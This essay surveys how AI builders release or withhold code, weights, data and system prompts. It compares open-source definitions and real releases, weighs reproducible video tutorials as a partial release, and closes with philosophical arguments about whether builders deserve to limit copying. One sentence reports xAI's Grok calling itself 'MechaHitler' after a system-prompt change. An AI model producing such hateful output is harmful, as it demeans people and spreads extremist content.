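# Releasing or withholding the source code of AI systems, and the case for sharing a video tutorial instead

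## The parts of an AI system and the ways to release them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is one or more programs that produce text, predictions or actions by applying what they have learned from data. Its builder can publish the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program, or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Some builders publish only a description, and many publish nothing. Programmers have argued for decades over whether to release source code, and the open source movement grew out of that argument. In AI, people now often use "open" to mean different kinds of release.

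People kept asking whether LetItDo, a voice agent for Android phones that handles WhatsApp messages, Spotify and grocery orders, would be open source. In May 2026 its maker explained the decision to keep the code private in *Why I'm not open sourcing my Android voice agent* (2026). The maker expected that if the code were public, somebody would host a copy and charge for it, customers who might have paid $5 a month would build their own, and possible buyers of the business would lose interest. The maker partly accepted the common objection that anyone could rebuild LetItDo in a week with AI coding tools, but thought that releasing the code would still cut a competitor's work from weeks to days. The maker's general rule was to open the code only after a product makes money, as marketing.

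Another option for such a builder is to withhold the code and publish a video tutorial complete enough that a willing viewer can follow it to build a working equivalent. The argument for this is based on desert, meaning what people are owed for what they have done: builders deserve to limit copying, and viewers who rebuild the system themselves still get one.

Code is one of several parts of an AI system, and withholding it can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what "the code" includes.

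### What a stranger can do with each part

The training code runs a large body of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of "numerical dials" (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026) until the model predicts well. The final settings of the dials are the weights. When somebody uses the finished model, the inference code loads the weights and computes an output from the input. The model usually runs inside a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and so makes it an agent. The instructions include the system prompt, standing text that the model receives along with the user's input. Training and use both take computing power.

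Someone who gets only the training code can read how the builder made the model, check the method for errors and borrow it, but has no model to run. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write in *Untangling AI Openness*, a law review article by an engineer and two law professors, that open training code makes replication possible, but replication also requires the data and chips.

Inference code is even less useful by itself, because running it with random numbers in place of the trained weights produces gibberish. It does describe the architecture, the structure that turns input into output, so an expert can tell from it what kind of model this is and roughly what it could do.

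Running a model from its weights takes only a little inference code, and every developer in the survey by Nobel and colleagues that published weights also published that code. With both, an outsider can run the model on her own machine, keep her data away from the developer, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own examples. She still can't see how the developer built it, what data went into it or why it behaves as it does. The computer scientist James Landay made this complaint in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), after Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had publicly defended open weights against possible restrictions in Washington. He said such releases were "open distribution" rather than open models.

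Data alone gives an outsider something to search and audit, and raw material for another model. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but they would still have to train a model to get a chatbot. An outsider can learn much more from the data when the rest of the system is released with it. Researchers working on Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, added new information to its training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model at stages of its training. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) presents the study as one that only a full release allows. Most developers still withhold their data. The French company Mistral cited competition when it declined to describe the data behind its Mistral 7B model, and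 Nobel and colleagues point to the copyright suits against OpenAI as a second reason for not disclosing data.

Someone who has only the system prompt can read the rules a developer set and paste them into another model, which will pick up some of the original model's manner but none of its ability. Prompts can still change a model's behavior a lot. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

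LetItDo's builder seems to have been guarding mostly the harness, the software around the model. The post lists the product's interface choices and a test matrix for different manufacturers' phones among its lasting advantages, and both are part of the harness. Someone who receives a whole harness can quickly have a working product if she supplies a model. One example is Odysseus, which Felix Kjellberg, the YouTuber known as PewDiePie, wrote mostly with AI models. He released version 1.0 in 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code. By 10 June, Net Influencer reported, it had about 66,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 8,100 forks (copies that other people make to work on). According to the documentation, users add a model themselves, either one that runs on their own hardware or a service such as OpenAI's. Kjellberg had documented the build on his channel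 for months before he released the code, according to NDTV Sports' *What Is Odysseus?*, so his audience got both the lesson and the code.

Computing power is the only part that nobody can put online for others to copy. Someone with plenty of chips but none of a builder's other parts can still train and run what other people have released, but not that builder's system. Even with the weights, someone with few chips may be unable to run the larger models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on a common index of ability. The best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of that index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three points below.

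### Four labels, tried on real releases

A *closed* system is one that the public can use, usually through an app or a paid programming interface, without having any of its parts. Anthropic's Claude 4, released in May 2025, is an example. Nobel and colleagues found that its training data, training code, inference code and weights were all private. The label is slightly too strong, though, because Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts.

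An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the builder withholds other parts of the system. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights and inference code under a permissive licence but withheld the training data and training code.

*Source-available* describes code that anyone may read but whose licence restricts some uses. The nearest well-known cases among models are Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 3, both from 2025. Anyone can download them, but their licences set conditions. Meta's requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. These restrictions apply to the weights, while the inference code for both models has a permissive licence, so "source-available" fits only by analogy. "Open-weight with a restricted licence" is clumsier but more accurate.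 Meta has marketed Llama as open source, but according to the European Open Source AI Index, which scores releases part by part, little about Llama is open apart from the weights, "the most inscrutable component".

*Open source* is the label people fight over. In general it means that the builder has released the system under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition for ordinary software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It grants those four freedoms for any purpose and without asking permission. It then adds a precondition: people must have the system in the form they would want if they were going to change it. For a system that learns, this form has to include:

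- the parameters, such as the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data and the settings of the training run;
- "data information", a full account of the training data.

The clause on data requires the builder to describe all of the data, including where it came from, how the builder selected and labelled it, and how it was processed. The description must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The builder must also list any data that others can obtain, including for a fee, but doesn't have to release the data itself, some of which the builder may have no right to share.

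That is very close to the standard the tutorial proposal sets for a whole system. The Open Source Initiative accepts instructions for rebuilding in place of the data, but not in place of the code. So a builder who withholds the code has not released open source AI, even if they publish a perfect tutorial.

The initiative gives Olmo as an example of a model that passes. Apertus, a Swiss public model from 2025, seems to pass too, because its makers released the weights, data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index lists both Apertus and Olmo 3 near the top.

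Releases like these are rare among the models that get the most attention. In August 2026 Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the initiative asks for. Mozilla chose which releases counted as notable, and its report praises the Swiss one, so the finding doesn't mean that nobody makes full releases. The ten-point checklist printed beside the count is mistakenly taken from the initiative's older definition for ordinary software. That definition has no clause on data, so a reader who relied on the checklist would not notice that the data recipes are missing.

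A licence approved by the Open Source Initiative does not make a model open source AI either. The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (August 2026) points out that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry such a licence. An approved licence on the weights gives people generous rights over the weights, but it does not give them the data or training code.

### Openness as several separate choices

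Nobel and colleagues think it is a mistake to call AI either open or closed, a habit inherited from ordinary software, where openness depended almost entirely on access to the source code. They split an AI system into eight components and give each its own range from closed to open: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer, and the human layer. Most of these match the parts above, and the application layer corresponds to the harness. Operational controls include content filters, and the records range from technical reports to usage logs. The human layer is the people who build the systems, along with their expertise and their freedom to take that expertise elsewhere.

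Their survey of models shows that a developer can release one part of a system and withhold another. The table gives part of the survey, and "open" in it means available under a permissive licence.

| Model | Training data | Training code | Inference code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | private | private | private | private |
| DeepSeek R1 | private | private | open | open |
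| Llama 4 (Meta) | private | private | open | restricted licence |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | private | private | open | restricted licence |
| Nemotron 4 (Nvidia) | partly open | open | open | open |
| Grok 1 (xAI) | private | private | open | open |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | private | private | private | private |

The same company can make opposite choices, as xAI did with Grok 1 and Grok 4.1. Nemotron has no good label at all. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, used Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example of an in-between case, because Nvidia releases a good amount of the data behind them but not all. And none of the ten models in the full survey comes with its running logs and performance figures, even where the weights are free to all. (The survey is too strict in one place. It records the Open Source Initiative's definition as requiring the training data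 itself, when the text asks for information about the data.)

Before this taxonomy, Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described release as a scale from fully closed to fully open. Lambert and the law review article both cite it. Giving each part its own scale is an improvement, because a system like Odysseus is hard to place on a single one. Its code is entirely open, but a user can run it on top of an entirely closed model. That user can inspect and change the harness but still depends on a company for the model. Nobel and colleagues describe the same effect in hardware. If only a few proprietary clusters of chips can serve an open-weight model, the closed hardware limits how useful the open weights are.

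Any release counts as somewhat open on a spectrum, so companies might get too much credit for releasing very little. Nobel and colleagues share part of this concern. They discuss "openwashing", in which a company takes credit for openness while withholding most of the system, and they note that the European Union's AI Act gives privileges to some models with open weights without requiring the release of their training data. The spectrum can be used alongside the Open Source Initiative's definition, which sets a minimum on three of the scales (data, code and weights) and reserves the name "open source" for systems that reach all three.

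Under the tutorial proposal, the builder withholds the source code, which for something like LetItDo mostly means the harness, and shares part of the human layer, the know-how of the person who did the work. This unusual combination could suit a harness that one person wrote, but it would do much less for a model whose value lies in weights that no viewer can afford to train.

### What the leading laboratories release

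As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. People use them through apps and programming interfaces, and the weights stay on the companies' servers. OpenAI and Google also release the weights of other models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemma. A new foundation for AI agents launched in December 2025 with donated projects including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md specification. Both belong to the harness, the layer that LetItDo's builder most wants to withhold.

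The best open-weight models are Chinese. In the ranking of 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduces, closed models held the first four places and open ones the next four. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August were open-weight, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

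## Video tutorials as a partial release

A builder who withholds her code but teaches people to rebuild the system in a video is making a partial release. She publishes some parts of the system, or a description of it, and keeps the rest private. How much she gives away depends on the video. A ten-minute tour of an agent's features gives a competitor very little, but if she types and explains every line on camera, a patient competitor can copy all the code.

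### What counts as a reproducible tutorial

A *reproducible tutorial* is a recorded lesson complete enough for a viewer to build a working equivalent of the system by following it. The equivalent must do the same job, but its files can differ from the builder's. The lesson is complete if no step depends on a file, setting or answer that only the builder can supply, though viewers may still install public software and pay for public services. The builder also has to say whom the lesson is for, since an experienced programmer can fill gaps that would stop a beginner.

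The way to check a tutorial is to give it to someone who has the stated skills but has never seen the code, and see whether the system they build works. The original builder is a poor judge of whether the tutorial is complete, because people tend not to notice steps they take out of habit.

A tutorial can meet the definition in two ways. The builder can show all the code for the viewer to retype, which is slow copying, since the viewer's files end up nearly the same as the builder's. Or the builder can explain the design and the hard parts, and the viewer can write her own code, which is rebuilding. Explaining the design is the better choice for a builder who wants to limit copying, but it makes it easy to leave out something the viewer needs.

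Many videos about software are only demonstrations. In October 2025 Felix Kjellberg (PewDiePie) showed viewers ChatOS, an early form of his AI workspace Odysseus. According to *PewDiePie goes all-in on self-hosting AI using modded GPUs* (Tom's Hardware), he ran it on a machine with ten graphics chips and showed it searching the web and retrieving facts from files on his computer. He named the models and some of the software, so a skilled viewer could copy the idea but would have to design nearly everything herself.

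A paper explains the method but usually skips steps. *Reproducibility2020*, a review of efforts to make laboratory research repeatable, notes that journal articles seldom contain step-by-step protocols. Authors sometimes write that they used a method "as previously described" when they had changed it. The review cites a survey in *Nature* in which nearly half of researchers felt that incomplete descriptions hindered attempts to reproduce methods.

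Some video courses include the builder's source code as a download. For example, in a twelve-hour video from the channel Code With Antonio, listed in The Course Shelf's *All Channels*, the teacher builds a platform for automating office work and links to the source code. A viewer whose version breaks can compare it with the teacher's. A public repository has the files, usually their history, and often a place to report faults, but it may explain very little.

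The table shows what each kind of release usually passes on.

| Release | Ideas | Exact code | Software versions | Tests | Later fixes | Permission to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | what the system does, little on how | no | rarely | no | no | no |
| Paper | the main method | seldom | sometimes | results, seldom the test code | rarely | not for the code |
| Reproducible tutorial, files withheld | yes, often with reasons | only what appears on screen | those of the recording day, if the builder mentions them | only if the builder films them | only in a new video | only what the builder grants |
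| Course with code download | yes, often with reasons | yes | usually | sometimes | if the teacher updates the files | depends on the licence |
| Public repository | varies, often thin | yes | usually | often | yes, while somebody maintains it | depends on the licence |

Mismatched software versions can stop a viewer completely. According to the documentation in an early copy of Odysseus, the program needs Python 3.11 or later, and if a user has installed both chromadb and chromadb-client, it starts normally but then its memory database fails. According to the same documentation, another service often occupies the program's usual network port on a Mac. A builder would probably mention such details in a video only if they caused trouble while she was recording. Someone who follows the video two years later will install newer packages, with conflicts that did not exist when she made it.

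### Handmade Hero

The maker of the video game Handmade Hero tried the arrangement that the tutorial proposal recommends for AI systems, making the lessons free but not the files.

The American programmer Casey Muratori started the series Handmade Hero on 17 November 2014. He wrote the game live online, for at most two hours a day so that people coding along at home could keep up. The recordings include all of the programming, and Muratori explained what he was doing and why as he went. Its website promised videos that explain "every single line of its source code".

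Muratori's company, Molly Rocket, sold pre-orders of Handmade Hero for $15. A pre-order included immediate access to the source code, every update, and a copy of the game when it was finished. Buyers got the code as it stood at the end of each day's session, so someone stuck on an early episode could compare her work with Muratori's at the same point.

Molly Rocket's *Handmade Hero License* lets buyers use the code, artwork and sound effects only for personal, non-commercial use in their own education. They may not share any part of these files without written permission. The release was narrower than source-available because only people who paid could read the files. The company promised to put all the code in the public domain two years after releasing the final version of the game. It wanted the delay to stop people from "directly cloning the game".

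Despite the restriction on the files, viewers could get the code by typing it out from the recordings. One fan did this when he wrote up the episodes as text. He wanted a written version partly because a viewer who misses a single edit can end up with a program that doesn't work.

Other followers rewrote the game in different programming languages. In *Handmade Hero Private GitHub Repository*, Muratori proposed a shared repository for pre-order customers that would hold his C code alongside ports to Rust, Go, Delphi and Swift. A port is better evidence of learning than a retyped copy, because the programmer has to understand what each part does before rewriting it in another language. But people who wrote ports may also have bought the C files, so their ports don't show that the videos alone were enough.

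The replies to Muratori's proposal are evidence that people still want the files when they have a thorough video. The people who replied could already watch an explanation of every line, but they were enthusiastic about getting the code in a more convenient form. One had been downloading the latest code every day or week and had written a script to import it into his own repository. Another thought the repository would be useful to people who had fallen behind.

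By July 2026 Molly Rocket had retired the series. It still sold the daily archives, but said that code orders "were never a significant source of funding" and offered refunds to early buyers who felt they hadn't got their money's worth. So the company had little code income to lose by offering the lessons free, or by releasing the files free as well. A free code release could still have cost it money, because Muratori said he was worried about a clone of the game, which could have hurt the game's sales.

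The promise was to release the code two years after the final version comes out, but the series has been retired, so that version may never come out. A builder who promises to release her code later should name a date, because projects often stop before they are finished.

The lessons have lasted better. In February 2026, more than eleven years after the first episode, the Handmade Network (2026), a community of programmers, began a group rewatch after a surge of interest in the series, planning to watch about two episodes a week. One forum member recalled another's estimate that most people watch 50 to 100 episodes, which would take this group six months to a year. If that second-hand estimate is roughly right, most viewers learn something about programming but never build the whole game.

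Another developer in the same community, the maker of Break Arcade Games Out, chose to release the source code. The developer wrote a small game in C in about two months and streamed the entire process. In *Game release!*, the developer announced the game on the Steam store and gave away its source code, with permission to modify it and use it commercially. The comparison is imperfect, because a clone would do less harm to a small game made for fun than to a professional one, but it shows that a developer can teach the whole process, release the code and still put the product in a store.

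### AI builders who show their work

Kjellberg showed his workspace on video for months and then released the code as Odysseus on 31 May 2026. In the launch video, quoted in 80 Level's *PewDiePie Releases His Own Self-Hosted AI Workspace Available for Free*, he said he released it because he believed in privacy and in people running their own software, and because he wanted help: "I'm releasing it because I want you to help me keep building it."

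Net Influencer's *PewDiePie Releases Free, Open-Source AI Workspace Targeting Creator Data Privacy* reports that by launch week, Kjellberg's project had 88 contributors and more than 860 open bug reports and proposed changes. Kjellberg had to ask publicly for help maintaining it. Users also found security holes, which were serious because the program can run commands on its owner's computer. If Kjellberg had published only a tutorial, viewers who followed it closely would have built the same holes into their own versions, and one person's fix would not have reached the others.

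People could install the workspace without rebuilding it. Android Authority's *I self-hosted PewDiePie's Odysseus AI workspace, and it's surprisingly brilliant* (July 2026) describes a reviewer's experience of running it at home. To install it by the recommended method, a user types four commands and then chooses a model.

Kjellberg also kept more control than the original MIT licence suggested. By 20 June, a software catalogue listed Odysseus under the AGPL, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to give its users the modified code. This would have partly addressed the concern of LetItDo's maker, since a rival could still host a copy and charge for it but couldn't keep the improvements private.

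Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax* (2026) reported on 2 October that Kjellberg had unveiled his next project, Ajax, a model he had fine-tuned for Odysseus. He was back at the demonstration stage, since the public could not yet download the model and he had not confirmed a licence for the weights.

Other people who teach AI methods on video charge for the files. Phillip Alcock designs AI workflows, which are sequences of prompts and steps, mostly for teachers. In *When you find your workflows for sale*, he explained why he had moved them behind a paid subscription. An educator he admired was selling a guide built on one of his workflows, which he recognised by the distinctive details he puts into some prompts to trace them. The missing credit upset him at least as much as the money. But he thought the copying might be innocent, because people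 may ask an AI model for a solution and get his work back without knowing whose it is.

Alcock planned to keep making free YouTube videos, but he doubted that this would protect him. He thought that explaining a method in public was "essentially giving your entire system" to people who could adapt and sell it. This is a problem for the tutorial proposal when a product consists mainly of prompts and know-how, because a complete lesson gives away nearly everything of value even if the files are withheld.

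Two other sellers use the same split between lesson and files. PingLearn's *Vibe Coding a 15K per Month SaaS with AI (Code Source)* is a $49 listing for the code of a subscription service with more than forty developer tools. The accompanying video shows how the seller built it with AI. Skool's *Level 2 Unlock* advertises a course on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a "Template Vault" where premium members get the templates and agents that the teacher builds each week. These customers are probably paying to save time, since they could follow the lesson and make the files themselves.

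Teaching may also be a shrinking business. *My 2025 in Review*, from the programming course maker Code with Andrea, reports that many educators are publishing less and that even large channels such as freeCodeCamp have declined sharply. A builder who hopes a free tutorial will bring in customers can't count on the audience that Muratori found in 2014.

### What a recording can carry

The best argument for video is that it can pass on *tacit knowledge*, skill that is easier to show than to write down. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* describes how new laboratory members learn a procedure from a written protocol and a colleague's practical guidance. People who get only the protocol run into ambiguities, and the article suggests that videos can capture some of what the text leaves out.

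Programmers have tacit knowledge too. An experienced builder knows which error messages she can ignore, which component to suspect first when an agent gives a strange answer, and when to abandon an approach. The finished code contains her final solution but little trace of her earlier attempts. Muratori's recordings included his mistakes and his search for their causes, which a more polished lesson would have left out.

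Researchers have measured the effect of video mostly in medical training, where students learn procedures with their hands:

- *Effectiveness of an educational video as an instrument to refresh and reinforce* reports a randomised trial with 223 nursing students. Those who watched a video to refresh a technique scored 42.95 on average when they performed it, against 36.76 for those who received written information. The best students in both groups scored 53. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a change of teaching material.
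- In *Audiovisual Resources on the Teaching Process in Surgical Technique*, 24 pairs of students with no surgical training performed an operation on pigs. Half had conventional teaching and half had conventional teaching plus a video. The pairs with the video asked 79 questions in total, against 196 for the others, and instructors stepped in 22 times rather than 109. They were also about eight minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be chance.
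- *Live demonstration versus procedural video* compared a recording with a live teacher for an orthodontic laboratory exercise. The 49 students scored almost the same, 6.7 with the recording and 6.6 with the teacher. With so few students, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The surgical result is the most relevant to the tutorial proposal because a viewer at home has nobody to ask. But that video supplemented the usual teaching, so any extra instruction might have produced some of the benefit. The nursing students were refreshing a technique, which is easier than learning one for the first time.

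It's also unclear how far this carries over to software. A video can show details of how to hold a needle that written instructions leave out. But a program's text specifies its behaviour much more exactly than a written protocol specifies a nurse's movements. Video should therefore help a programmer most with making decisions and finding faults, and least with the code itself, which she would be better off reading.

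*What Is the Best Way For Developers to Learn New Software Tools?* (2017), a University of Stuttgart study, compared a video tutorial for a new tool with a text version of the same content. The 42 undergraduates in the study used the tool after getting the video, the text or both. Those who had both preferred the video for learning something new and the text for looking up what they had missed. This finding concerns preference, and using a tool is much easier than rebuilding one, but it matches what the followers of Handmade Hero wanted, which was the lesson and the files together. A builder who publishes only the video withholds the material that people use when they get stuck.

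### The limit of size

A builder can explain every line only if the program is short enough. Suppose she needs thirty seconds on average to type and explain a line, and records in two-hour sessions, the most Muratori allowed himself in a day. Suppose also that a careful viewer mistypes one line in a thousand. These figures are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend much on them.

| | 1,000 lines | 500,000 lines |
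|---|---|---|
| Recording time | about 8 hours | about 4,170 hours |
| Two-hour sessions | 5 | about 2,080 |
| Time to record, at five sessions a week | 1 week | 8 years |
| Time to watch, at two sessions a week | 2 to 3 weeks | 20 years |
| Lines the viewer mistypes | 1 | 500 |

Even if the builder worked three times as fast, at ten seconds a line, she would need more than two and a half years to record the larger system. Its programmers would change much of the code in that time, so the early episodes would be out of date. A viewer copying the large system would also make hundreds of typing errors, some of which would produce wrong results without any error message. A viewer copying the small system has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes, and otherwise has one or two to find.

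Video tutorials work well for small systems. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, rebuilt GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in one recorded lesson. A tutorial can also cover a simple agent harness. freeCodeCamp's *Build an AI Agent in Telegram with Vercel, Cursor, Composio* announces a free video course that shows viewers how to build a working agent from scratch, modelled on the open-source project OpenClaw.

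A tutorial can cover a larger system if the builder uses public parts. For Odysseus, Kjellberg built the agent on opencode and adapted the research feature from Tongyi DeepResearch, both existing projects. A tutorial for such a system could tell viewers to install those parts and then explain only the code that joins them. This would make the lesson much shorter, but it depends on other builders having released their code.

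A builder can also make a tutorial by narrating her prompts while a coding agent writes the code. Pat Walls, who founded the business site Starter Story, did this in Mixergy's *He Claude Code*. YouTube had labelled his company's videos dangerous, and he feared losing the channel, so he built a small version of YouTube in a couple of hours. He then offered to repeat the work from scratch and show viewers every prompt. The length of such a tutorial depends on how many decisions the builder has to explain, and a few prompts can produce thousands of lines of code.

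Prompts specify a program less precisely than code does, though. The same prompt can produce a different program each time, so two viewers may get different faults. Walls was also rebuilding only the early, simple form of a video site. In a large, mature product, much of the code exists because something once went wrong for a real user, and the builder would have to remember and explain each case. LetItDo's test results for different manufacturers' phones are knowledge of this kind. Its maker could read them out in a video, but that would give away one of the advantages the maker wanted to keep.

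A video tutorial can teach viewers how to train a similar model, but its narration can't pass on the model's weights. Ajax, the model Kjellberg showed in October, has nine billion weights, which would take about 285 years to read aloud at one per second.

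## Do builders deserve to limit copying?

Builders who keep their code private usually explain that releasing it would cost them money. The argument for the video tutorial depends instead on what builders deserve. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. Someone who builds a system by her own work deserves something for it.
2. What she deserves includes limiting who copies the system, and not only credit or pay.
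3. If she has a duty to share her knowledge, a reproducible tutorial fulfils it.
4. The effort that the tutorial demands keeps copying limited.

So she may publish the tutorial and withhold the code.

Several builders hold parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have published all of it, so this version is a reconstruction. Step 3 depends on what other people lose when a builder withholds code, and step 4 depends on how hard it is to rebuild a system without the code. Steps 1 and 2 are about what people deserve, and philosophers of property have long argued over both.

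The argument can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the effort of rebuilding a system from its tutorial protects the builder by keeping the number of copies small. On the second, a viewer who makes that effort earns her copy. If a million patient viewers rebuild the system, the effort has not kept the number of copies small, but every viewer has earned hers. If instead a single viewer gives the transcript to a coding agent and has a working system within hours, there is only one extra copy, but she has done almost nothing to earn it.

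### Builders who hold part of the argument

The closest real case is Josh Comeau's blog. In *Why My Blog is Closed-Source* (2020), he explained why he was keeping the code of his rebuilt website private and would write detailed tutorials on its features instead. Some of his reasons were practical. For example, public code would have exposed his unfinished drafts and made it easier for attackers to find security holes. But he also objected to copycats. He had offered to review portfolio websites for developers early in their careers, and three people sent him sites identical to one by the developer Brittany Chiang. Two had copied her repository and changed the name and projects, and the third had rebuilt the site from scratch. Chiang's licence allowed all of this, but it bothered Comeau that people were taking credit for her work.

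He was happy for readers to borrow single features, so he never meant his tutorials to teach them how to reproduce the whole site. His complaint also supports step 1 better than step 2, because it is mainly about credit. He thought thanking him in the footer wouldn't help, since few visitors would read it, but that is a reason to give credit more visibly.

On 24 April 2026, a solo developer posting as langs asked on Hacker News, a forum for programmers: *How do solo devs protect their work* in the age of vibe coding, when people can program by telling an AI model what they want? The developer's AI infrastructure project had leading results on several well-known benchmarks, and its main value was an algorithm developed through many failed attempts. Releasing the code would bring users, feedback and credibility, but it would also expose the algorithm, and AI models can now easily turn a repository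 into a different implementation. The developer worried that a large organisation might ship its own version and get all the attention, "and in the end I get nothing".

That last complaint sounds like it is about what a builder deserves, but nearly all the replies gave business advice, and none discussed whether langs deserved to keep the algorithm. A developer who sells security scanning wrote that the algorithm had never protected the product. In the developer's view, support, maintenance and the handling of odd cases mattered more, and solo projects fail from lack of progress rather than theft. Another reply suggested releasing everything except the parts that gave the technical advantage.

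Petko Petkov is more explicit in *Why I May Not Open Source Our Tools*, where he calls releasing his company's internal software a bad idea, but not "for any moral reason". He builds AI tools, and every so often he considers releasing the harnesses and other internal software that the company has written over the years, but each time he decides against it. He thinks releasing them isn't worthwhile for either the maintainer or the community.

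### Desert, incentives and prudence

People can defend withholding code on three quite different grounds: desert, incentives and prudence. An argument from desert is based on what the builder has already done. An argument from incentives is based on a prediction about builders in general, that fewer people will make useful things if anyone can copy them. An argument from prudence is based only on what is good for this builder.

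To separate what builders deserve from the effects of copying, imagine a programmer who has finished a tool for her own use. She will never sell it, and she will keep writing tools whatever happens to this one. If somebody copies it, she loses nothing, and no fewer tools get written in the future. Any complaint she still has must rest on what she deserves, or on something else about her relation to the work.

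Petkov's reasons mostly fall under prudence.

| Petkov's reason | Kind of argument |
|---|---|
| Hardly anyone would use the released tools. People would read them for reference and build their own. | Prudence |
| The company would have to do the marketing and review a flood of patches written by AI models. | Prudence |
| The code reflects the particular needs of the company's users, so releasing it would give away a competitive advantage. | Prudence |
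| Software may cost its maker $20,000 to $100,000, and a competitor can have a copy for almost nothing. | Prudence as Petkov uses it. It becomes an incentive argument if builders stop investing, and a desert argument if the free ride is unfair. |
| Cheap copying is removing the advantage that made open source worth doing. | Incentives |

None of these depends on the idea that Petkov deserves to limit copying. He comes closest to claiming this when he writes that a program's peculiar way of doing things makes it "yours", but he draws a commercial conclusion from that. His case also depends on the market. He suspects that open source is going through a cycle and may open up again, but if he deserved to limit copying, he would still deserve to after conditions improved.

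A builder's self-interest can equally be a reason to release code. In *A selfish personal argument for releasing code as Open Source*, Simon Willison (2025) described his frustration at having written a lot of code for employers that he could never use again. So for about six years he had put an open source licence on nearly everything he wrote. He called releasing code with documentation and tests "a sneaky way of solving a problem permanently", because he could then reuse it whoever employed him.

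Willison's argument works best for small, reusable pieces of code and for people who change jobs. The maker of the voice agent LetItDo, who has no employer to lose the code to, can keep it in a private repository. But Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, also reported that the makers of the drawing library tldraw were moving its tests to a private repository, apparently because a thorough set of tests is now enough to rebuild a library from scratch. He found this worrying for open source projects that have to make money. Builders therefore have to work out for each product which policy serves them better.

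The argument from incentives needs evidence about builders in general. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement in the 1980s, thought people who made this argument exaggerated. In *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, he accepted that raising money for software was a real problem but pointed out that people had found other ways to do it. He had once made his living from custom improvements to his own free programs. Clients paid for the improvements they wanted, and each one then went into the version everybody could use. This answers the claim that nobody would write software without control over copying, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that people would write less, since a solo builder with no clients yet can't live on custom work.

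### Whether building something earns a return

John Locke gave the best-known account of how work creates a claim in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1690). The legal scholar Mala Chatterjee sets out its steps in *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* (2022). The earth starts as everyone's common property, but each person owns herself and so owns her labour. When she works on something held in common, for instance by picking an apple, she mixes her labour with it and it becomes hers. Locke also required her to leave "enough, and as good" for other people and to take no more than she can use.

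Locke did not himself extend his argument about the apple picker to intellectual work such as programming, though it is easy to do so. The legal scholar Wendy Gordon writes that people have wrongly credited him with an explicit defence of intellectual property, and Chatterjee notes that in 1694 Locke objected to exclusive rights in books that had been in print for fifty years. Locke also defended private property for its good consequences, a reason that has little to do with desert. Justin Hughes, another legal scholar, points out that Locke thought private property would "increase the common stock of mankind".

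In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick attacked the idea that someone comes to own a thing by mixing her labour with it, asking why she doesn't lose the labour instead. If she pours a can of tomato juice into the sea and the molecules spread evenly through the water, she loses the juice without coming to own the sea. A programmer who adds a few lines to an enormous public library seems to be in much the same position.

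The best reply is that labour earns a claim by making something valuable, rather than by being mixed with it. Law & Liberty's *Why Intellectual Property Rights* defends intellectual property on this basis, as the proper return for productive, value-creating work. This answers the tomato juice example, because pouring juice into the sea improves nothing. But Nozick had already considered this version and asked why the claim should cover the whole object rather than just the value the worker added. Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable*, a response to the earlier essay, agrees that Locke admired labour of every sort but denies that admiring the work means approving property rights in the result.

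The nineteenth-century anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon asked more bluntly why the public should reward someone for work that it never asked her to do. In *Deserving to Own Intellectual Property*, the philosopher Lawrence Becker (1993) thinks we can answer Proudhon, but only with a narrow principle. If a person benefits the public through permissible actions that she had no duty to perform, she deserves a fitting and proportional benefit in return. A return is fitting if she can accept it as good. It is proportional if the public gives up no more to provide it than she gave up to do the work. For example, a child may gain enormously from a bicycle that an adult gives her, but she doesn't owe the adult a luxury car.

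Step 1 survives in this form, but only for builders whose work benefits other people. Under Becker's principle, a builder who keeps a system entirely to herself has no claim, however hard she worked, while one who sells a useful app or teaches people to make one does. The tutorial therefore helps establish what the public owes her, whereas in step 3 it only fulfils her duty to share.

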